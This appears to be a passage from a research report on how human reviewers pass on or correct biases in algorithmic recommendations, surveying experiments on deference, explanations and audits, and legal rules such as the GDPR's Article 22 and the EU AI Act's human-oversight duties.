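A reviewer who disagrees with a usually accurate tool should often defer to it. Suppose a tool makes the right yes-or-no decision in 90% of cases, a reviewer does so in 75%, and their errors are unrelated. The tool is right and the reviewer wrong in 22.5% of cases, and the reverse is true in 7.5%. The tool is therefore right in three out of four disagreements, and a reviewer who knows nothing more should follow it every time.

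Now suppose that all the tool's errors fall on one group, which makes up a fifth of the cases. The tool is right about only half of that group, so when the reviewer and the tool disagree about someone in it, the reviewer is right three times out of four. The best policy is to override the tool for this group and follow it for everyone else. To find that policy, the reviewer needs to know how decisions turned out for each group. Without that feedback, the reviewer has only the tool's overall record, which supports following the tool every time and so passing on all of its bias.

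Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested how people treat advice when they get no feedback. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background, and a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. Sele and Chugunova chose recommendations that differed by at most 2 percentiles between the two sources, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could change it.

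Those who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time, about equally often whether it came from an algorithm or another person. When they did, they moved the algorithm's answer by about 10.5 percentiles and the person's by about 11.4. They thus deferred slightly more to practically the same advice when it was labeled "algorithm". That is a sign of automation bias, but a difference of less than one percentile would pass on little bias by itself.

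The changes also made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles for people who could adjust the recommendations and 17.4 for those who couldn't, although the first group felt more confident in its predictions. Participants had some reason to try, since they could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy.

Participants were particularly poor at correcting large mistakes. When a recommendation was at least 26 percentiles off, they changed it 60% of the time, compared with 64% for smaller errors, and they made smaller adjustments. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed as an "emergency brake". But participants saw only the same nine facts about each pupil as the model, so they couldn't have known when a pupil had done far better than those facts suggested. The experiment shows what happens when reviewers add no information of their own, as is the case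 for many people who check a score against the file that produced it.

Reviewers who usually agree with a tool are not necessarily deferring to it, however. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. Many of those agreements could be about inmates whom anyone would call low-risk. Staff click one button to validate the assessment or another to modify it, and they do not record a judgment of their own, so the agreement rate doesn't show what they would have decided without the tool.

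Reviewers have less reason to defer to a tool when they have relevant information it lacks. In the hiring game in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), only the algorithm had data on each applicant's personality type, and only participants knew the role. Participants given recommendations designed to complement their knowledge made better decisions than either the algorithm or people alone, which they could not have done by copying its advice. Allegheny County's hotline workers also had information their tool lacked when they caught faulty scores.

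### What an override can cost the reviewer

Reviewers may also follow a recommendation they don't believe. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model someone who chooses between a safe action, such as detaining a defendant, and a risky one, such as release. A recommendation can affect the choice by informing the person about the risk. It can also change how bad a mistake is for that person, because a release that goes wrong is worse for a judge who ignored advice to detain than for one who followed advice to release.

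In a simplified version, suppose that a failed release costs the judge 4 and detaining anyone costs 1. At a risk of p, releasing the defendant costs 4p on average, so the judge releases people whose risk is below 25%. Now suppose that a failure costs an extra 1 if the judge had overridden a recommendation to detain. The cut-off becomes:

cut-off = cost of detention ÷ (cost of failed release + extra cost) = 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 20%

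The judge would now detain someone with a 22% risk, without having changed their mind about the risk at all. (In McLaughlin and Spiess's own model, detention has a cost only when it was unnecessary. A failed release then has to cost 3 instead of 4 to give the same two cut-offs.)

A judge can notice a tool's bias and still pass it on. Suppose a tool overstates the risk of Black defendants, and a judge corrects for this and estimates the same 22% risk for one Black and one white defendant. The tool recommends detention only for the Black defendant. The judge releases the white defendant and detains the Black one, because only the Black defendant's release would go against the tool's recommendation and be hard to defend if it went wrong.

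McLaughlin and Spiess give several reasons why the extra penalty might exist. Doctors accused of malpractice have to show that they followed accepted practice, which is harder if they ignored a recommended test. A manager can more easily explain a disappointing recruit if the software also recommended the candidate. People who evaluate judges are supposed to assess the reasoning in an opinion and not what happened later, but if they know the outcome, it can affect their view of the reasoning.

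Reviewers often face smaller penalties for being too cautious than for being too lenient. An unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but seldom leads to a lawsuit, and nobody sees how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Fear of blame should therefore make reviewers much more reluctant to override harsh recommendations than lenient ones. A tool that is too harsh on one group is then more dangerous than one that is too lenient on another, even if both create the same gap.

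The extra penalty can come from the judge's own aversion to losses rather than from an employer or a court. According to prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose under risk, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and measure both from a reference point. If the recommendation is that reference point, the judge feels doing worse than the algorithm more strongly than doing better by the same amount. If the penalties are 1 for an unnecessary detention and 3 for a failed release, as in the model, and the judge feels losses twice as strongly as gains, the cut-off falls from 25% to 14% after a recommendation to detain and rises to 40% after a recommendation to release.

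Fear of being blamed for an error pushes reviewers to accept a recommendation most strongly when they are in doubt. It has no effect when they are certain, because they run no risk of being wrong. In the extreme, reviewers disregard so much of what they know that they would make better decisions with no recommendation. By contrast, a fixed burden on every override, such as an extra form, applies even when the override is correct, so a reviewer may accept a recommendation they know is wrong.

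The evidence for the model is mostly indirect. In Kentucky, a recommendation changed bail decisions even for defendants about whom the judges learned nothing new. This is consistent with recommendations affecting blame, but it could have other explanations. The model fits the Dane County judge poorly. That judge overturned harsh recommendations about four times as often as lenient ones, while a judge who mainly feared blame for a release would be expected to do the reverse. Strong views about cash bail can evidently outweigh the fear of being solely responsible for a decision.

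### When the reviewer puts the characteristic back

Organisations often remove a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, from an algorithm's data to make its recommendations fairer. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that doing so can increase disparities when a person makes the final decision.

Suppose men score 2 points higher on average in some job than women with the same CV, but the recruiter believes the difference is 10 points. Software that uses sex predicts 70 for a man and 68 for a woman with that CV. If the recruiter gives equal weight to the software's gap and their own, they end up with a gap of 6 points.

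Software that ignores sex predicts 69 for both. A recruiter who knows this has learned nothing about the difference between men and women, so they have no reason to stop believing in the 10-point gap. They treat 69 as an average, add 5 points for the man and subtract 5 for the woman.

| Gap between the man and the woman | Software uses sex | Software ignores sex |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 2 points | 0 points |
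| Recruiter with the software | 6 points | 10 points |

Removing information about sex reduced the software's gap by 2 points but increased the recruiter's by 4, so pass-through was −2. An audit of the software alone would have shown an improvement.

The reversal depends on the recruiter's reasoning. A recruiter who averaged their own predictions with the software's would end up with a gap of 5 points if the software ignored sex and 6 if it used it, so removing sex would help a little. The reversal also depends on the software's estimate being closer to the truth than the recruiter's. If the software had learned from years of unfair performance reviews that men were 15 points better, including sex would make the recruiter's estimate less accurate.

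Gillis and colleagues also ran a lab experiment. According to the abstract of a later talk by Gillis, *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Max Planck Institute, 2025), the experiment confirmed that leaving out protected characteristics can have "unintended consequences for fairness". The abstract's wording is less specific than the model's prediction.

In the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers, leaving out nationality did not remove the German professionals' own leaning, which is what the model would predict. Leaving out gender, however, protected women from the software's bias towards men.

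### Workload and loyalty

Even a reviewer who could find a bias needs time to look for it. Suppose that judging a case independently takes ten minutes and accepting the recommendation takes one. In an eight-hour day with 100 cases, a reviewer can judge 42 independently and must accept the recommendation in the other 58. If the caseload doubles, the reviewer can judge only 31 independently, because the extra acceptances also take time. The share of cases judged independently falls from 42% to 16%.

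But extra time does little to help reviewers who have no way to check a recommendation. The workers who saw GPT-4's suggested labels took their time and still adopted most of them.

Reviewers who find a bias may leave it in place out of loyalty to their employer. Some professionals interviewed after the Commission's experiment put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a lender's software favours one group and the loans are profitable, a loyal bank employee may regard this as good business and leave it alone. The same loyalty would lead the employee to correct a bias that loses the bank money, if they noticed it. Loyalty should matter less for judges, who do not work for the legislature or the company that designed their tool.

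### When to expect high or low pass-through

These causes have different effects, so an organisation can use them to judge how much of a tool's bias its reviewers are likely to pass on.

| Cause | High pass-through | Low pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Bias is invisible in single cases | Candidates are close, and the reviewer sees few at a time | A weaker candidate visibly ranks above a stronger one |
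| Deference is reasonable | The tool is usually right, and the reviewer gets no feedback and knows nothing extra | The reviewer has other information, or learns where the tool fails |
| Overriding is costly | The case is doubtful, and a failed override would be visible | The reviewer is certain, or nobody would see the mistake |
| Reviewers hold beliefs about groups | The reviewer takes the tool's predictions at face value | The reviewer knows the tool ignores group membership and adjusts for it |
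| Workload is heavy | Accepting is much quicker than judging independently | The reviewer has time and some means of checking |
| The reviewer is loyal to the employer | The bias serves the employer's interests | The bias harms the employer, or the reviewer is independent |

Several of these factors can apply to the same job and have opposite effects. Kentucky's judges had only minutes for each decision, which alone would suggest high pass-through. But they were independent of the legislature, and a judge who demanded money bail against its advice ran little risk of a visible mistake, so pass-through was low. The recruiters in the CV task had nobody to blame them and no employer to please. But they saw four closely matched candidates, two with a tick beside their names, and got no feedback, which was enough to produce a pass-through of about 0.8.

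## Which changes to the review process help?

A change to the review process helps if less of the algorithm's bias reaches the final decisions while reviewers still follow its good advice. Many measures make reviewers less likely to follow the algorithm's advice, whether good or bad. That may be worthwhile if the algorithm is badly biased, but it makes decisions less accurate if the algorithm is sound. Reviewers' opinions of a measure are a poor guide to whether it works, since people in several experiments misjudged how much an algorithm had influenced them.

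### Judging before seeing the output

Reviewers can record their own decision before seeing the algorithm's, then revise it if they wish. The algorithm then can't affect how they first read the file, although it can still change their minds.

Whether reviewers see an algorithm's advice before or after forming their own view seems to matter. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, cites an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy in which people adopted the advice significantly more often if they received it first. But the adoption rate counts both good and bad advice, so this doesn't show that judging first makes people better at telling them apart.

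People who make their own judgment first are still influenced by advice. The South Korean employees who had already divided up a pension still passed on about 37% of the difference between two AI portfolios. In Almog's own experiment, 220 Americans sorted 50 blurred photographs into categories such as "bear" and "oven", then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Under ordinary conditions, they switched about 45% of the time.

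In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first wrote down an answer and how likely they thought it was to be right. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an early language model, which they knew was usually but not always right. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model.

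Results from medical imaging are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI and then with its predictions. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7%, although part of the gain may have come from seeing the scans twice. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice from the start, and none measured bias against a social group. We therefore don't know how much bias reviewers would remove by judging cases before seeing the advice.

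The more certain benefit of having reviewers judge a case before they see the algorithm's output is a record of their own view. Without one, nobody can tell whether they agreed with the algorithm or deferred to it, as with the prison staff in Catalonia. By contrast, in the simulation in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors first said whether an X-ray showed a collapsed lung or whether they would order a CT scan to find out. After seeing the AI's annotation, they said whether it had made them drop a scan or had confirmed their decision.

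An employer could use such records to look for bias. Suppose recruiters initially want to interview 100 men and 100 women, and the software rejects 20 of the men and 40 of the women. If recruiters accept half of these rejections for each sex, 10 men and 20 women lose their interviews. The employer could see from the records that the recruiters treated both sexes alike but that twice as many women as men lost interviews because of the software.

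Having reviewers judge every case before they see the software's output takes time. At ten minutes a case, 100 cases take more than two working days, and the software saves none of that time. An organisation could instead ask for a first judgment on a randomly chosen tenth of cases, which would take 100 minutes and still give it a baseline. Neither version removes biases that reviewers brought with them or have already learned from the software.

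### Flags instead of instructions

Rewording an algorithm's output takes almost no effort. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested two wordings on 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told them to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The same summary described a Black man to some participants and a White man to others, and in some versions the man was Muslim.

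One group saw no AI output. The others saw output from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for Black and Muslim men. Some saw this output as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag when the model detected a risk of violence, and nothing otherwise.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a ratio of 1.5 would turn a 40% chance of a police call into a 50% chance.

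| What participants saw | Clinicians: Black vs White | Clinicians: Muslim vs no religion given | Others: Black vs White | Others: Muslim vs no religion given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased instructions | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased instructions | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Unbiased flags | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flags | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

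Only the four ratios for biased instructions differ from 1 by more than chance would explain. Clinical experience gave no protection.

A biased instruction to call the police multiplied the odds of a police call by 2.8 among clinicians and 3.8 among the other participants, while a biased flag had no detectable effect on either group. An instruction covers both whether the man is dangerous and what to do about it, whereas a flag covers only the danger, so the reviewer has to return to the call summary to decide what to do. That is probably part of the reason the flags did less harm, but participants also paid much less attention to them.

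The non-experts didn't clearly follow the unbiased flags either, so the new wording kept the bias out of their decisions by removing nearly all of the flags' influence. Clinicians seem more discerning, since unbiased flags raised their odds of calling the police by 57% and biased flags did not raise them. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians stopped taking it seriously. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the difference between the two kinds of flag's effects at the edge of statistical significance, so I wouldn't rely on that difference.

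By the same kind of calculation, the advantage of flags over instructions is clear for religion but less certain for race. The summaries also stated the man's race, which may have made participants more cautious. Because the calls had no right answers, the experiment can't show how much useful information people lost by ignoring the flags.

Flags also reflect value judgments. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article on decision-support software, argues that descriptive outputs leave the value judgment to a person but can still favour some goals over others. Somebody chose to flag the risk that a man in crisis would hurt others and not, say, the risk that he would hurt himself. A numerical description can also anchor people's judgments, as the altered COMPAS scores did without recommending anything.

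### Explanations

Regulators and developers often hope that reviewers will catch a bias if they can see how the algorithm reached its answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians used case notes and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time.

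Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate, while others were deliberately biased, such as by rating pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

| AI shown | Change in accuracy, no heatmap | Change in accuracy, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
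| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.0 points |

The news site Healthcare Dive reports that the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, which could be chance. They did mark areas irrelevant to the lungs, such as bones whose low density indicated the patient's age. But a clinician had to notice that the area was irrelevant, work out that it stood for age, and discount the diagnosis. Adding such images to the AI's predictions raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy only from 87.7% to 88.5%, which could also be chance.

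A plainer explanation can make people more suspicious of an AI's recommendations without making their decisions more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 people to sort short biographies into professors and teachers, using AI recommendations. Everyone saw the same recommendations, but the screen highlighted job-related words, such as "research", for some participants and gendered words, such as "husband", for others. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw gendered words, and that these overrides were no more accurate.

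The extra overrides still changed how mistakes were divided between women and men. Without explanations, people mistook female professors for teachers 19 percentage points more often than male professors. Highlighting gendered words cut that gap to 10 points, because people made the mistake less often with women and more often with men. Highlighting job-related words widened it. An employer could therefore make the same recommendations look fairer, and have fewer of them overridden, by choosing which words to highlight.

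Lending decisions show a similar gap between noticing a bias and correcting it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 Americans to predict which loan applicants would repay on time. The model predicted timely repayment for three in five men and two in five women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model marked down graduates of women's colleges. Half the conditions included a bar chart showing how much each fact counted toward the model's prediction.

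Participants who saw an explanatory chart that included gender were more likely to call the model unfair, but they approved fewer women than participants without a chart. Participants who saw universities also approved fewer women when they had the chart, and they didn't notice the unfairness. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction.

Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed a common legal test, which requires women's approval rate to be at least 80% of men's. This didn't make decisions fairer among people without charts, even when they also learned which colleges were mostly female. It did help people who had charts showing which applicants the bias had affected. In the gender version, they approved more women, but not enough to clearly raise the ratio of women's to men's approvals. In the university version,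 their decisions became fairer.

The gender version had more approvals of people who would repay late but fewer refusals of people who would repay on time, so accuracy barely changed.

A newer experiment combined the warning and the chart in one picture. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 people decide on parole for profiles based on real defendants. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers measured the gap between each person's parole denial rates for Black and White candidates, regardless of which group was denied more often. The gap was smaller when people saw the recommendation, and smaller still when they also saw the chart.

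Unfortunately, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Small numbers produce large differences by accident. Somebody who tossed a coin for every case would show an average gap that shrinks in the same way:

| Condition | Decisions per person | Observed racial gap | Gap from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With AI | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
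| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter. But the match with the coin is so close that the unequal numbers could account for the whole improvement. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and participants rated the version with the chart as significantly harder to use.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a way to predict when an explanation will be worth showing. It reanalyses two earlier studies and finds that explanations helped people spot deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little that people couldn't already see. An organisation could test whether explanations are likely to help by first having a few reviewers work without them and seeing what they miss.

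### Making reviewers think harder

Recchia and colleagues also tried to force deliberation. Before questioning the language model, half of their participants read arguments that a model had written for both possible answers. This made them more cautious. Talking with the model multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 3 on average, compared with 5 for the other participants. Someone who started undecided would end up 74% sure of the model's answer after reading the arguments, compared with 83% without them.

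People who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. Across all questions, 73% of their final answers were right, compared with 69% for the other group, but the planned test showed no clear benefit. The probabilities stated by people who had read both arguments were also somewhat less accurate. The task took about seven minutes a question, far longer than many reviewers have.

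Fact-checking didn't reliably help either. In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Some received structured guidance for their research, but it gave no overall advantage. People can easily find support online for an answer they already have in mind.

For a biased recommender, the equivalent would be to show a recruiter the best case for and against interviewing each applicant, but this is still only a proposal. It might expose unsupported recommendations, but when candidates are nearly equal, both cases will sound reasonable and the recruiter may still follow the green tick. Requiring more clicks is unlikely to help much, because people accepted selfish defaults about as often when they had to confirm them as when they didn't.

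Warnings have a mixed record. They helped the students who classified tissue images and the participants in Goyal and colleagues' study who had charts. They did not help those without charts, or the people who wrote essays with an opinionated assistant. Most of these results fit the idea that a warning works when people can find the cases it applies to. The European recruiters and bankers are an exception, because they had both a warning and a way to find the cases, and the combination made no difference.

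Training has promising but indirect evidence. Nearly 67% of the clinicians in Jabbour's trial didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, so there is something to teach. In the Colorado child welfare trial, where scores seemed to improve decisions, workers had learned in training what they knew that the tool did not, as Almog points out. But the trial randomly assigned the scores and not the training, so it can't show what the training contributed. (The implicit association test that made recruiters' choices somewhat less stereotyped did not measurably loosen their dependence on the software.)

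### Giving advice only where it helps

McLaughlin and Spiess proposed that an algorithm give no recommendation when it is least certain, because fear of blame can push reviewers towards a recommendation that contains little information. They have since tested several forms of advice on 1,083 people in the hiring game from *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*.

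Participants decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. They knew each applicant's role, and the algorithm used the applicant's personality type. All of the engineers, 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants were good. In the table, "ordinary" advice is the algorithm's best guess for all applicants of a given personality type. "Targeted" advice is its best guess for just the sales and communications applicants of that type, leaving out the engineers, whom participants could judge without help.

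| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | 76.2% |
| Ordinary, with silence on some types | 78.8% |
| Targeted | 81.6% |
| Targeted, with silence on some types | 80.1% |

Adding silence to the ordinary advice improved results by 2.6 percentage points. Targeting the advice improved them by 5.4, and adding silence to targeted advice brought no further gain, perhaps because the rules became harder to follow. The targeted algorithm would have done no better than the ordinary one if it had decided alone, because it advised against some good engineers. Targeting helped because participants knew to overrule the algorithm in those cases. They departed from the targeted advice 25.6% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary advice, so a manager who judged the software by how often staff agreed with it would have picked the less effective ordinary version.

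Real employers rarely know so precisely what their reviewers can judge unaided. Even in this simple game, 376 of the 961 people who received advice misunderstood at least one question about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were clearer among those who answered every question correctly. The game also had no social groups, so it tested accuracy but not bias.

Hospitals could divide the work more sharply between doctors and AI. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of combining doctors and an AI model that read chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The model did better on easy images and doctors on difficult ones. Results were better than with either alone when the model read every image first and doctors read those on which its confidence was low. But doctors don't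 review the model's high-confidence readings, so if those are wrong for one group of patients, that bias goes entirely uncorrected.

A different rule would withhold advice where an audit has found it to be biased. In the earlier example, the tool is always right about four fifths of cases and right half the time about the remaining group, while reviewers are right 75% of the time. Following the tool in every case gives 90% accuracy. Withholding its advice for the remaining group raises overall accuracy to 95%, and accuracy within that group from 50% to 75%. None of these experiments tried such a rule. It depends on somebody finding the bias first, and on reviewers not treating missing advice as a bad sign about the person.

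### Checking the reviewers

An organisation can also audit overrides by counting how many favourable and unfavourable recommendations reviewers reverse for each group. Researchers have done this after the fact in Kentucky and Allegheny County, but no one has tested whether regular audits make reviewers fairer.

Such an audit needs about 200 recommended applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap if reviewers turn down 20% of recommended women and 10% of recommended men. That is more than many recruiters see in a year, so an employer would have to pool its recruiters' cases. It would also have to compare recruiters with one another, because a gap can come from differences between reviewers, as it did in Kentucky. Even then, the audit only finds a difference in treatment, and someone has to read the files to decide whether it is justified.

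Being watched can make reviewers less accurate. Almog told half the participants in the photograph experiment that a short video call at the end would include a review of how often they had switched to the AI's answer compared with the average. The other half had the same call without the review. Pay depended only on accuracy. Expecting the review lowered use of the AI by 4.5 percentage points and accuracy by 2.7 points, from about 82%. The effect was stronger among participants from minority groups. People apparently didn't want a stranger to think they relied on the AI.

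That review counted how often people followed the AI, which is a poor measure of how well they used it. An audit that scored the quality of their decisions might not have the same effect, but Almog didn't test one.

A manager could measure the quality of review more directly by planting cases with known errors in the queue and recording how many the reviewers catch. Experimenters do this routinely, but it is still a proposal as a regular way to improve human review. Reviewers can do well on easy planted errors and poorly on hard ones, as Beck and colleagues showed. To test for discrimination, a manager could plant a recommendation that ranks a plainly stronger woman below a man, or give the same CV to different reviewers under different names. Someone has to remove the planted cases before they affect a real applicant, and reviewers may learn to recognise them.

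Systematic feedback on outcomes would, in principle, show reviewers the tool's record for each group, which they usually lack. The feedback should come as totals, because a single alarming case can mislead reviewers, as it did the less skilled bail judges.

Totals still don't show what rejected applicants would have done if hired, or jailed defendants if released. An employer could learn this by interviewing and hiring a few borderline applicants at random, though it would end up with some weaker recruits. A court can hardly release people at random, but where cases are assigned to judges more or less by chance, it can compare lenient judges with strict ones, as Angelova and colleagues did.

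## What does the law ask of human review, and can reviewers deliver it?

Laws and official guidance differ in how much they require of a reviewer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 documents, including laws, guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk tools. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. Another 14 stress that a person must remain free to depart from the output, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

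### Decisions that nobody reviews

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

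This intervention happens only after the decision, and only if the person affected asks for it. The preamble addresses discrimination separately, stating that organisations should prevent discriminatory effects through suitable statistical procedures and technical and organisational measures. Article 22 does not make the reviewer responsible for finding a pattern of bias.

The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a loophole. A lender could pay someone to approve whatever the software proposes and then argue that the article no longer applies. Green notes that European data protection authorities reject this argument in their guidance, which requires human review to be more than "a token gesture".

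The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole further in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. In that case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data on her and erase allegedly incorrect entries. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

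The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score because it made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if clients give the score a "determining role" in granting credit. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), adds that the German court still had to check whether national law validly authorised the scoring. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

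After this ruling, an employee's signature on each refusal does not settle whether the decision was automated, because a court can look at what happens to people with low scores. Looking at those outcomes is close to testing for pass-through, although a loan officer who never saw the score might have refused most of the same people. The ruling does not set a percentage at which a score's role becomes "determining".

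The EDPS's 2025 paper, which offers practical advice and not legal interpretation, recommends that organisations presume a process is automated wherever reviewers rely heavily on recommendations. It also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the tool's recommendation in 95% of cases.

Judging review by how often people disagree with the software creates an incentive to disagree. According to Green, some European and British guidance already treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is solely automated. A lender could lower its agreement rate by overturning a few recommendations at random. This would leave most of any gap between groups in place and, if the software was usually right, make the decisions less accurate.

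### Meaningful involvement in Britain and America

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. In 2020 guidance that Green quotes, the UK's data protection regulator had similarly said that Article 22 still applied to a decision that a person had merely "rubber-stamped".

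The new wording makes it harder to pass off a token reviewer as a decision-maker, but it doesn't settle how much involvement is enough. The workers who labelled texts with GPT-4's suggestions adopted most of those suggestions, but they appeared careful, so an inspector watching them would probably have called their involvement meaningful.

A 2020 Washington State law lets state and local agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions "are subject to meaningful human review". Green counts the law among the policies under which reviewers should have the competence and authority to override the software.

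American courts have also relied on human review to justify using a tool. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any.

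### What the AI Act expects reviewers to do

The EU's AI Act requires human review of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants (European Commission, *Article 14*). Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also enable reviewers to understand a system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

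These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

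Even then, a system already on the market will be exempt until its design changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy recruitment software in 2027 and use it for years without these duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Article 14 is mostly about what reviewers are able to do. It does not require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. The evidence is more encouraging for some of the abilities it lists than for others.

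**Spotting malfunctions.** People can spot a fault when it shows up in a single case. Allegheny County's hotline workers corrected many scores that were too low for a family's history. Bias against a group seldom shows up in a single case, and reviewers may need hundreds of cases to detect it. The Omnibus may help more here than Article 14, because it lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That makes it easier to count outcomes by group, but organisations that only use a system are not required to process data for this purpose.

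**Staying aware of automation bias.** A person can know about automation bias and still follow a bad recommendation. In experiments, warnings sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference.

The requirement also falls on the developer, who can put a warning in the manual but doesn't control the reviewer's workload. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on developers does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias. The Omnibus has softened the general duty to train staff, so organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

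**Interpreting the output.** Explanations of an algorithm's output have helped little in most experiments, and can make decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

Reviewers with formal authority to override an algorithm may be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they received. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Freedom to override doesn't ensure better decisions either, since nine out of ten bail judges in one American city did worse than the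 algorithm when they overrode it.

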